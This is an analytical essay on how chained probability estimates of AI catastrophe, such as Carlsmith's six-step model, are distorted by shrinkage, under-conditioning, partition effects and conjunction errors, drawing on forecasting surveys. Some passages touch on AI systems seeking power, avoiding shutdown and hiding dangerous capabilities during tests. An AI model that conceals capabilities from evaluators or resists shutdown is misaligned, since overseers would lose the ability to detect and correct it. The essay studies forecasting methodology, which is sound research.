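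Other researchers have found a similar pattern with evidence that people actually see. Aina and colleagues cite two recent studies in which people over-reacted to weak signals. Aina and colleagues deliberately left weak signals out of their own experiment, so their results cannot show how often people over-react to a hypothetical.

Respondents making a chained estimate are most likely to over-react to a step that gives them little new information. Most people already expect companies to have strong incentives to build capable AI, so supposing that they do should hardly change their estimates for the later steps. A respondent who treats it as strong evidence will rate those steps too high. An AI failure that caused a trillion dollars of damage would be much stronger evidence, and the greater risk in that case is that respondents adjust their estimates too little.

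Forecasters also differ in how they update. In a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, the most accurate participants made frequent, small updates, while the less skilled tended either to confirm their first judgement or to revise it rarely and by a lot. They were responding to real news rather than hypothetical conditions, but the results suggest that some respondents in a group may under-react to a condition while others over-react to it.

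Over-reacting to earlier steps causes little error in the two-world example. A respondent who becomes certain after one step that alignment is hard still writes only 90% for each later step, because the steps can fail even in the hard world. Her total is about three points too high. If she forgot that the steps can fail and wrote 100% from the second step on, her total would be 50%.

### Conditional forecasts about AI

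In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI catastrophe and eleven sceptics, and asked how their estimates of AI risk would change after particular events. The concerned group were specialists in the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, the probability of each of a list of earlier events, and the probability of catastrophe if that event happened. The researchers then used these answers to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

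The table gives the median probability of catastrophe in each case. The last two rows cover two versions of one question, about AI killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events.

| Event | Concerned: if it happens | Concerned: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers at war for at least a year by 2030 | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
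| World output at least 15% above its previous peak in some year by 2070 | 26% | 20% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| US rules by 2030 requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two escalating deadly events by 2030, longer forecast | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Two escalating deadly events by 2030, ten-minute forecast | 37% | 23% | 0.32% | 0.10% |

Participants clearly responded to some conditions. In the longer forecast, the sceptics' median was thirteen times as high given two deadly events as without them. In another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when experts supposed that AI had gained certain capabilities. These figures make it unlikely that experts simply ignore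 conditions, but they don't show whether the experts adjusted their estimates enough, since nobody knows the correct answers.

A consistency check also does not settle whether respondents conditioned on earlier steps. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for forecasts that contradicted each other, such as a 10% chance of an event, a 50% chance of catastrophe if it happened, and only a 1% chance of catastrophe overall. They dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts as impossible or wildly implausible. A respondent who ignored every condition would have passed, because giving the same estimate with and without the condition never produces a contradiction. Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer insisted that the figures in their chain were properly conditional, but a reader cannot confirm this from the numbers alone.

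Participants in the study also had to suppose only one event per question, never several surprising events at once. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that the events are presumably related. For example, if evaluators found that AI systems seek power, it would also be more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI on its own. The later steps of a chained estimate require supposing several such events together, and it is unknown how participants would have answered then.

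The best test would compare what people say they would believe after an event with what they believe once it happens. Parry, Williams and colleagues gathered the data for such a comparison in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks, and to say how the results would affect the risk from biology. They repeated the survey after the forecasters had learned the results. The AI had helped less than most of them expected, which makes the test better, since people who see what they expected have little reason to change their beliefs. But even a surprising trial result is a much smaller change from the present than the world at the fifth step of Carlsmith's model.

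The same test for AI catastrophe will take longer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports conditional forecasts of human extinction from eight forecasters, seven of them officially designated superforecasters. It lists a follow-up as future work, to begin when the first questions reach their deadlines in 2030.

### When an earlier step makes the next one less likely

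In the two-world example, each step that happens is evidence that the later steps will happen too, so a respondent who under-conditions always gives too low an estimate. Real steps can also provoke a response that makes later steps less likely. A trillion-dollar AI failure would be evidence that AI is hard to control, but it might also lead governments to shut down dangerous systems. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, using the example of a company's security system. A breach will probably lead the company to change the system, so the experts' earlier estimate of its failure rate may no longer apply.

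Suppose that the fourth step in the example is such a failure, and that in the world where alignment is hard, the reaction to it cuts the chance of the fifth step, disempowerment, from 90% to 30%. The correct total then drops from 26.6% to 8.9%. A respondent who infers from the failure that alignment must be hard, but forgets that the failure would also cause people to react, still writes 90% for the fifth step. Her total stays at 26.6%, three times the correct figure.

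A respondent who ignores the failure can overestimate or underestimate the chance that disempowerment follows it. If disempowerment can also come without warning, a failure that provokes a strong response may make disempowerment less likely. Suppose a major failure has a 50% chance of happening, and disempowerment follows 10% of the time after a failure and 40% of the time without one. The overall chance of disempowerment is then 25%. Using 25% for the step after the failure gives a 12.5% chance of a failure followed by disempowerment, but the correct figure is 5%.

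This reversal cannot happen if disempowerment can only result from such a failure, as in Carlsmith's fifth step. Every scenario with disempowerment then includes the failure, so assuming the failure can only raise the probability of disempowerment, however strong the response. A respondent who ignored the condition entirely would still give too low an estimate. In Carlsmith's model, the realistic way to overstate the fifth step is to imagine the danger but not the response to it.

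The forecasts about deadly AI events show both effects. In the longer version, the sceptics' median was higher if the events happened, while the concerned group's was lower. One explanation is that the sceptics would learn that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. Concerned participants already believed that, so they might mainly learn that the world had been warned while it could still act. But in the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median was higher if the events happened, and each median is based on at most eleven people, so the direction for that group is uncertain.

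One question from McCaslin and colleagues leaves less room for this disagreement. It supposed that AI caused large-scale deaths and that the response was ineffectual, so respondents didn't have to guess whether the deaths would bring AI under control. Based on the forecasters' answers, it was the most informative of the questions the researchers compared.

Individual forecasters disagreed even more sharply about what an event would imply. One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Ume, put the chance of catastrophe at 60%, but at only 3% if evaluators found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to do all this would probably hide it in a test, so a system that revealed it was probably aligned. The large drop follows from Ume's view of what else would have to be true, though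 it might look like over-reaction.

Ten of the 22 participants thought very rapid economic growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. One participant, Vincent, took such growth as a sign of powerful AI and gave a 60% chance of catastrophe if it happened and 14% if it did not. Another, Stella, noticed that the question did not count output from AI outside human control. Growth would then mean that people had learned to control very capable systems, so Stella gave a 1% chance of catastrophe with such growth and 20% without it.

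Their answers imply overall estimates of about 30% for Vincent and 10% for Stella. If each had ignored the condition and used the overall estimate, Vincent's probability for rapid growth followed by catastrophe would have been half what it should be, and Stella's would have been ten times too high.

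## How multiplication carries the errors into the total

Shrinkage towards fifty percent lowers a chained estimate when the steps' probabilities are above fifty percent and raises it when they are below. The effect of under-conditioning depends on how the steps are related. Multiplication combines the errors, so mistakes that would hardly matter in a single answer can together change the total severalfold.

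### A model of shrinkage

One simple model supposes that a respondent's log-odds are a fixed fraction of the log-odds her evidence warrants:

reported log-odds = k × warranted log-odds

If k is 1, she reports what her evidence supports. If k is 0, she answers 50% to every question. Any value in between moves her answers part of the way towards 50%.

Setting k = 0.5 halves the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. If her evidence supports 90%, the odds are 9, so she reports odds of 3, or 75%. If it supports 10%, the odds are 1/9, so she reports odds of 1/3, or 25%. The table shows the effect on some six-step chains.

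| Warranted answers | Reported answers | Correct total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 90% | Six at 75% | 53% | 18% |
| Six at 50% | Six at 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Six at 10% | Six at 25% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 4,100 |
| Three at 90%, three at 10% | Three at 75%, three at 25% | 0.07% | 0.66% |

Shrinkage pulls the estimated probability of each step toward one half. Multiplying these estimates therefore gives a total that is too low when the steps are likely and too high when they are unlikely.

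When a chain mixes likely and unlikely steps, errors in the unlikely steps affect the total more. The last row has as many high steps as low ones, all equally far from 50%, yet the reported total is nine times too high. Reporting 90% as 75% lowers a step's value by a sixth, while reporting 10% as 25% multiplies it by two and a half.

This also limits how far shrinkage can lower the total. With k = 0.5, a step whose correct probability is above one half never loses more than 17% of its value. The largest loss occurs when the correct probability is 85% and the respondent reports 71%. Six such steps would give about a third of the correct total, so this much shrinkage cannot make a six-step estimate more than about three times too low. There is no such limit on how far shrinkage can raise the total. A step with a correct probability of 1 in 10,000 is reported as 1%, which is a hundred times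 too high.

The model has a history in psychology. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, found very similar distortions of probability and frequency in a wide range of perceptual, motor and decision tasks. In their model, which *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) also describes, the log-odds of the perceived probability are a linear function of the log-odds of the true one, with slope k. The intercept determines the one probability that people don't distort, which is 50% when the intercept is zero, as in the formula above.

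According to *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019), experimenters can change both the slope and the intercept, so a value of k from one task may not apply to another. Nobody can measure k for AI catastrophe. The 0.5 used here is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

### Undoing the same shrinkage in three chains

If respondents had shrunk their answers with k = 0.5, an analyst could recover the warranted probabilities by doubling the log-odds, which means squaring the odds. An answer of 65% has odds of 1.86, and squaring them gives odds of 3.45, or a probability of about 78%.

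The next table does this for three published chains. The first is Carlsmith's own. The second uses the average answers from Froolow's survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The third uses the median answers of superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, from *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Froolow's chain differs slightly from the others. It assumes the AI has been invented, so it starts with incentives, and it adds a step to exclude disasters people cause by deliberately giving the AI a catastrophic task.

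| Step | Carlsmith | Froolow's survey | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% → 77.5% | 97.2% → 99.9% | 80% → 94.1% |
| 2 | 80% → 94.1% | 72.8% → 87.8% | 90% → 98.8% |
| 3 | 40% → 30.8% | 62.5% → 73.5% | 58% → 65.6% |
| 4 | 65% → 77.5% | 85.1% → 97.0% | 25% → 10.0% |
| 5 | 40% → 30.8% | 57.0% → 63.7% | 5% → 0.28% |
| 6 | 95% → 99.7% | 87.2% → 97.9% | 40% → 30.8% |
| Total | 5.1% → 5.3% | 18.7% → 39% | 0.2% → 0.005% |

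The same correction leaves one total almost unchanged, doubles another and divides the third by forty. So even if respondents shrink their answers, whether the total is too high or too low depends on what those answers are.

Carlsmith's total barely changes because two large corrections nearly cancel. Correcting his four answers above one half raises the total by 76%, and correcting the two answers of 40% then cuts it by 41%. This assumes he shrank every answer equally. If he had shrunk only the four high answers, the corrected total would be 9.0%. If he had shrunk only the two answers of 40%, it would be 3.0%. The second case is plausible because he found the third step hard to think about, and people may shrink their answers more when they are unsure.

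All of Froolow's averages are above one half, so the correction can only raise his total. The superforecasters' total falls mostly because of the fifth step, the disempowerment of humanity. The correction reduces the product of their first four medians from about 10% to 6%, but it divides the fifth median by eighteen.

That last change is hard to believe. Forecasters who answer 5% have already gone well below the middle of the scale, yet the formula treats their answer as if they meant about 1 in 360. A correction that stretches log-odds always has the largest effect on low answers, where a typical respondent may need it least.

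The results also depend on how much shrinkage the analyst assumes. The table repeats the calculation for three values of k.

| Assumed k | Carlsmith | Froolow's survey | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shrinkage) | 5.1% | 18.7% | 0.21% |
| 2/3 | 5.6% | 29% | 0.036% |
| 1/2 | 5.3% | 39% | 0.005% |
| 1/3 | 3.8% | 54% | 0.00008% |

As k gets smaller, Carlsmith's total rises and then falls, because the corrected versions of his high answers approach 100% and can't rise much further, while those of his two 40% answers keep dropping.

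Carlsmith's result is much more sensitive to the assumption that people shrink towards 50%. If they instead move halfway, in log-odds, towards one third, an answer of 40% has been pulled down from a warranted 47%. Correcting all six steps in this way gives a total of 16%, three times the published figure. The small change from 5.1% to 5.3% is therefore poor evidence that his estimate is free of this kind of error.

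No value of k can recover information from an answer of exactly 50%, because its log-odds are zero and stay zero when multiplied. Nate Silver's six answers of 50% about Trump would still multiply to 1.6% after the correction. A fifty-fifty response is therefore better treated as a missing answer than as a shrunken one.

In his survey, Froolow also asked for a direct estimate of the total, which allows a rough check on how strong the shrinkage was. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, close to the chained total of 18.7%. People can shrink direct estimates too, and because this one is below 50%, shrinkage would have made it too high. Correcting for shrinkage of k = 0.5 would lower the direct estimate to 8% and raise the chained total to 39%. Correcting for much milder shrinkage, with k at about 0.9, would bring both to 21%.

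The near agreement between the direct estimate and the chained total would count against strong shrinkage if respondents had formed the two separately and shrunk both equally. But they may have adjusted the direct estimate to fit the steps, or shrunk the two by different amounts. Under-conditioning could also explain why the chained total was slightly lower. And the figures are averages over many people, which may not show the same pattern as one person's answers.

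### How relative errors compound

When probabilities are multiplied, their relative errors multiply too. If a respondent underestimates each of six steps by 10%, her total is 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the correct total. For example, if the correct probability of each step is 80% and she answers 72%, each answer looks only slightly cautious, but the total drops from 26% to 14%. If she overestimated every step by 10%, the total would be 77% too high.

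Errors of the same size in percentage points can have very different effects on the total. Answering 90% instead of 95% lowers the total by about 5%, while answering 5% instead of 10% halves it.

Log-odds can also mislead, because an error of a given size in log-odds changes the total more when the probability is low. Saying 90% instead of 99% makes the odds eleven times too low but lowers the total by only 9%. Saying 10% instead of 1% makes the odds eleven times too high and the total ten times too high.

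Because no probability can exceed 100%, a chained estimate can never be higher than its lowest answer, and high answers at other steps cannot make up for a very low one. Suppose six steps each deserve 90%, but a respondent answers 9% at one of them. Her total falls from 53% to 5.3%, and even if she answered 100% at every other step, it would rise only to 9%. The superforecasters' median of 5% for the fifth step would have kept their total at or below 5%, whatever they had said about the other steps.

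In a related point about uncertainty, Froolow notes that a total will be low if any one of its inputs is low. If each of six steps independently has a 10% chance of receiving a very low answer, 47% of chains will contain at least one. A survey of this kind can therefore produce many tiny totals even when tiny answers are rare at every step.

### Errors that several steps share

Random errors partly cancel if they are unrelated, because a respondent may estimate too high at one step and too low at the next. They cancel much less when they share a cause, such as a gloomy mood or general confidence that engineers will fix whatever goes wrong.

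Logarithms make this easy to calculate, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. Suppose the error in the log of each answer has standard deviation σ, and the errors at any two steps have correlation ρ. For n steps,

variance of the log of the total = n × σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The table shows the factor by which a typical total is wrong when σ = 0.2, which means that a typical answer is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.2.

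| Correlation between errors | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 11 |

Doubling the number of steps from six to twelve makes the estimate only a little less reliable if the errors are unrelated, but if they are perfectly correlated, the error in the total grows from a factor of about three to a factor of about eleven. The formula works best for steps with probabilities in the middle of the scale, since a step whose correct probability is 95% can't be overestimated by much.

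*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives the random error of an estimate built from parts and compares it with the error of a direct answer. In the example here, a six-step estimate would be more accurate than a direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of two if the errors in the steps were unrelated, but less accurate if those errors had a correlation of 0.5.

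Carlsmith saw some of this cancellation in his own numbers. When he drew each figure at random from a range, the totals varied somewhat less than the 1% to 40% he got from low-end and high-end figures. He noted that the random draws missed some correlations, so they may have made his estimate look more stable than it was.

Shrinkage is a shared habit too, but in a mixed chain it raises some answers and lowers others, as it may have done in Carlsmith's. A general optimism or pessimism about AI moves the answers at every step in the same direction, so the errors don't offset each other.

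Multiplying standalone probabilities also gives too low a total when the steps share the same uncertainty. Suppose two steps have the same unknown probability, which is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the chance of both steps happening is 9% if the probability is 30% and 49% if it is 70%, which averages 29%.

The general formula is E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X), where X is the unknown probability, E is the average and Var is the variance. In the example, the variance is 0.04, which accounts for the missing four percentage points. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, discusses this problem in safety studies of nuclear plants and finds a significant difference for a pair of backup components whose failure rates share the same uncertainty.

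*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when an AI system carries out a task in several steps, calibration at every step does not guarantee a calibrated total. A system is calibrated if steps it rates at 50% succeed half the time, and likewise for every other rating. Suppose two steps depend on the same coin flip, so that a rating of 50% is right for each and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, they succeed together half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, they never succeed together.

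They also give a formula for the mistake a respondent makes at a later step if she ignores the earlier ones:

conditional probability − standalone probability = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

Here p is the standalone probability of the step, R is the probability that all the earlier steps happen, and ρ is the correlation between this step and the event that all the earlier ones happen. Suppose p is 50% and ρ is 0.2, a fairly weak correlation. If the earlier steps have a 50% chance of all happening, the correct conditional probability is 60%. If they have only a 10% chance, it is 80%. Under-conditioning therefore tends to cause larger errors late in a chain, where respondents have to suppose a combination of events they thought unlikely.

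Lin and colleagues measured this effect in two AI models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In both models, success at a step was positively correlated with success at earlier steps, and beyond the first few steps the product of the standalone success rates was too low. The evidence was weaker for chains of questions, where only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, and it was small. The amount of dependence evidently varies a lot between kinds of chain, so these measurements cannot be used to estimate the dependence between steps leading to AI catastrophe.

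Nuclear regulators deal with unknown dependence between errors by setting a minimum joint probability. If an accident requires three operator errors and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplication gives one in a billion. But a single cause, such as an operator falling ill, could produce all three. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests using a joint probability of at least 1 in 100,000 when analysts decide whether they can leave such an accident out of a study. To use a lower figure for this decision, they have to analyse the dependence in detail. The minimum is crude, but it keeps the estimate from falling far below the chance of one shared cause.

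Shrinkage and under-conditioning can reinforce each other or cancel out. Suppose a step has a probability of 60% on its own but 90% once the earlier steps have happened. A respondent who ignores the earlier steps starts from 60%, and shrinkage with k = 0.5 lowers her estimate further, to 55%. Now suppose the standalone probability is 5% and the conditional one is 20%. Ignoring the earlier steps gives her 5%, but shrinkage raises her estimate to 19%. The two errors nearly cancel, so an analyst who corrected only the shrinkage would make her estimate less accurate by moving it back to 5%.

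### Several routes to the same outcome

Some critics think it is wrong to model this risk as a chain of steps. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland worries that Carlsmith's framing may bias people towards estimates that are too low. He compares his concern to that of Nate Soares, who thought it might be more natural to describe the risk as a set of alternative routes to catastrophe. In such a model, shrinkage can raise the total estimate instead of lowering it.

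Suppose there are six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. A respondent who shrinks her answers with k = 0.5 gives each route 25%, and her total becomes 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%.

To avoid catastrophe, all six routes have to fail, and each has a 90% chance of failing. This is the same calculation as for the chain of six likely steps. Shrinkage reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 53% to 18%, so it raises the chance of catastrophe from 47% to 82%. Jenner's guess that such a survey would overestimate the risk fits this calculation if most respondents think each route is unlikely.

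Rewording the questions to ask whether each step will not happen does not correct the shrinkage by itself. The log-odds that something will not happen are the log-odds that it will, with the sign reversed, so the model shrinks both by the same proportion. When Carlsmith reworded his six steps as ways for things to go well, his answers were exactly 100% minus the originals, so they imply the same total and do not show whether he had shrunk his estimates.

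Dependence between the routes has the reverse effect, lowering the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and each of six routes has a 19% chance in the dangerous case and a 1% chance in the safe one. Each route's average chance is 10%, but the chance of at least one is 39%, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. A respondent who treated them as independent would say 47%. If she also raised each answer from 10% to 25%, she would say 82%, more than twice the correct figure.

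## How the choice and number of steps changes the estimate

An outcome that deserves a probability of 90% can look unlikely when an analyst describes it as 24 conditions that must all hold. If a respondent gives each condition 95%, the probabilities multiply to only 29%. To reach 90%, she would have to give each one about 99.6%, and hardly anyone can judge whether a condition deserves 95% or 99.6%.

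| Number of steps | Total with 80% at each | Total with 90% at each | Total with 95% at each | Answer needed at each step for a total of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% | 96.5% |
| 6 | 26% | 53% | 74% | 98.3% |
| 12 | 7% | 28% | 54% | 99.1% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 8% | 29% | 99.6% |

The number of steps would not change the estimate of someone who conditioned each step perfectly on the earlier ones. If the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely, the chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one third, the same as the chance of drawing one, because the first blue bean makes the rest certain. A respondent who writes one third for the first bean but never goes above 95% for a later one ends up with at most about 0.2%.

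### Equal shares for each possibility

People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to start by assigning each the same probability. Psychologists call this starting point the ignorance prior. It leads to an error called partition dependence, in which estimates change with how a question divides the possibilities.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced the error by wording questions about the same event differently. People asked for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, so the equal share is 1/2. When asked for the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven, and the equal share drops to 1/7.

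In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans. Half saw wording that suggested two possibilities, and the other half saw wording that suggested more.

| Question | Equal share, two possibilities | Equal share, more possibilities | Median answer, two possibilities | Median answer, more possibilities |
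|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day out of seven | 50% | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Sports, one outcome out of seven | 50% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Shares, one company out of 30 | 50% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Weather, five days out of seven | 50% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| Job offer, one candidate out of ten | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% |

The question about five days helps to rule out the simpler explanation that one kind of wording just makes people give lower numbers, because there the wording with more possibilities raised the answers, as the equal shares predict. For the job offer, people had some evidence from part of a recommendation letter, and the wording still moved the median by twenty points. But the difference for the company was too small to distinguish from chance, and most of the effects were weaker than in 2003. The wording also made no clear difference when people chose between bets without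 giving a number.

In the five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that the bias towards equal probabilities shrank as people knew more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. They suggest that people start by giving each option the same probability and then adjust too little. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models how people form probability judgements, also predicts a stronger bias when people know less. Nobody has much experience of AI systems disempowering humanity, so on this account the bias should be strong at the later steps of Carlsmith's model.

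An equal split between yes and no gives each answer a probability of 50%. Six such probabilities multiply to 1.6%, while one direct question about the whole outcome starts at 50%. Partition dependence, the tendency to shift estimates toward an equal split, can therefore pull a chained estimate down and a direct estimate up, even when both concern the same event.

The options within a step also affect the estimate. Suppose a respondent's evidence supports 90% for each of six steps, but her answer is a weighted average that, for illustration, puts 70% of the weight on her evidence and 30% on the equal share.

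| Options the survey lists for each step | Equal share for "it happens" | Her answer | Six-step total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens, or it does not | 50% | 78% | 23% |
| One way to happen, three ways to fail | 25% | 70.5% | 12% |
| Three ways to happen, one way to fail | 75% | 85.5% | 39% |

Her evidence supports a total of 53%. The survey's designer could raise her estimate from 12% to 39% without adding or removing a step. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases* (2016) reports that anchoring persisted even in carefully designed questionnaires, and that the amount of bias changed with the order of the questions and with whether they shared a screen.

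Conditional questions can also lead people to assign equal probabilities. Fox and Levav found in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, eliminate those that the condition excludes, and count the rest. Someone who imagines three outcomes of a trillion-dollar AI failure (a ban, a return to normal after repairs, and disempowerment) would then give disempowerment a probability of one third. If she split the ban into a national and an international one, she would give disempowerment one quarter. Neither estimate reflects what the failure implies about how hard AI is to control.

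### What happens when a question names the parts

Naming the parts of an event tends to make it seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this "unpacking" in 1994. They asked Stanford students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students rated heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average answers totaled 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate rose from 32% to 53% when the question named accidents and homicides.

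The effect depends on which examples are named. In later experiments, Steven Sloman and colleagues lowered people's estimates by naming untypical examples, such as less common causes of death, which seemed to draw attention away from the typical ones.

Listing the ways a step could happen will probably raise an analyst's estimate of its probability, and listing the ways it could fail will probably lower it. A chain of steps therefore tends to bias the estimate of catastrophe downward, because it usually includes every condition for catastrophe but few of the routes to each condition. A list of alternative routes tends to bias the estimate upward, because it includes every route but not the conditions each one needs.

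People also overlook what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a final branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to that branch. A second group saw a diagram without several of the main branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that estimate should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Fox and Clemen think this happened partly because people tend to give each branch an equal share, and "all other problems" still counts as one branch when others are removed.

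### Direct estimates have their own error

When people judge a combination of events as a whole, they often overestimate the chance that all of them will happen. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between two bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. People made the reverse mistake with a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most preferred the single draw at 50%, although the seven tries had a 52% chance of winning.

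To explain these results, Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust too little for the other six. A plan that needs many things to go right will then seem too likely to succeed, and a complex system that fails when any of its parts fails, such as a nuclear reactor, will seem too safe. Likewise, a direct estimate of a catastrophe's probability should be too high if the catastrophe requires six things to happen, and too low if any of six failures is enough. Someone who estimates the risk directly therefore still has to decide which description is right to know which way the estimate is likely to be biased.

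In their best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

They also tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group gave the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another gave the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and this suspension of relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination, even though the combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

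It is unclear which group made the mistake. The mention of an invasion may have raised the second group's answers by giving them a vivid story. It may also have shown them a route to a break in relations that the first group failed to think of, in which case the first group's figure was too low. A respondent who gives a direct estimate of AI catastrophe could make either error, overestimating the risk because of a vivid story or underestimating it because they missed a route to catastrophe.

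The conjunction fallacy appears only in some cases. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists, each from a separate group. But for James, a college dropout from a Bohemian family, the average was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists, which is at least in the right order. So a direct estimate may contain the error, depending on how coherent the story is.

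### Whether splitting a question improves accuracy

The best evidence on whether splitting a question into parts makes estimates more accurate comes from questions with known answers. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong published experiments in which 280 people estimated quantities either directly or by estimating the parts and multiplying them. Splitting the question improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise it often made the answers worse.

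Splitting an estimate into steps may help less with the probability of AI catastrophe than with very large quantities, even though people's uncertainty about AI catastrophe seems to favour splitting. A direct guess at a very large quantity can be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, which leaves a lot of room for the errors in the parts to be smaller. A probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far too high a direct guess can be. People also often know something about the parts of a quantity, such as a population and an average rate of use, whereas a respondent may know no more about the fifth step of Carlsmith's model than about the whole outcome.

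Experiments on splitting probability judgments into parts gave mixed results. In 1993 Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin found that splitting improved neither the accuracy nor the calibration of people's probability distributions for uncertain quantities. Stephen Hora and colleagues found that it improved calibration in a similar experiment that year. Don Kleinmuntz and colleagues also found a benefit in 1996, when people judged an event's probability under each of a full set of conditions and the researchers took a weighted average of the answers. An error under one condition affects only part of that average, whereas an error at any step in a chain changes the whole estimate by the same factor.

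These experiments support splitting a question when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Otherwise, they give little reason to prefer splitting it over estimating the whole directly, or the reverse. None of them used six conditional steps leading to an unprecedented event.

### Whether survival or catastrophe needs more to go right

Soares thinks Carlsmith should have broken down the path to avoiding catastrophe, not the path to catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He points out that Carlsmith's 5% is between these figures and very close to their geometric mean. This is suggestive at most, since many honest estimates would also fall in that range.

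Soares also tested himself, and his rough answers to the three-step version multiplied to 77%. He predicted that the six-step version would give a lower total, and his answers to it multiplied to 69%. Dropping the step about strong incentives cannot explain the difference, because he had given it 100%. He was on guard against the problem and still got a lower number from the longer list, though only by about a tenth.

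Soares's main objection is to Carlsmith's positively worded version, which put the chance that things go well at about 95%. He argues that this version is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things is enough for humanity to survive. Answers near 50% at each step then give a survival chance of about 63 in 64 with six steps and 7 in 8 with three, so this version's agreement with Carlsmith's original estimate is not reassuring.

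Soares thought a real check required a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. His example had three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%, and so catastrophe at 77.5%. An analyst who gets both this figure and 5% from a list of things that must go wrong has to work out which list is wrong.

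Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still cope, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when one or more conditions failed, the estimate for survival would rise from 22.5% to 38%. Critics usually raise this objection, that some steps are optional, against chains leading to catastrophe, but it applies equally to chains leading to survival.

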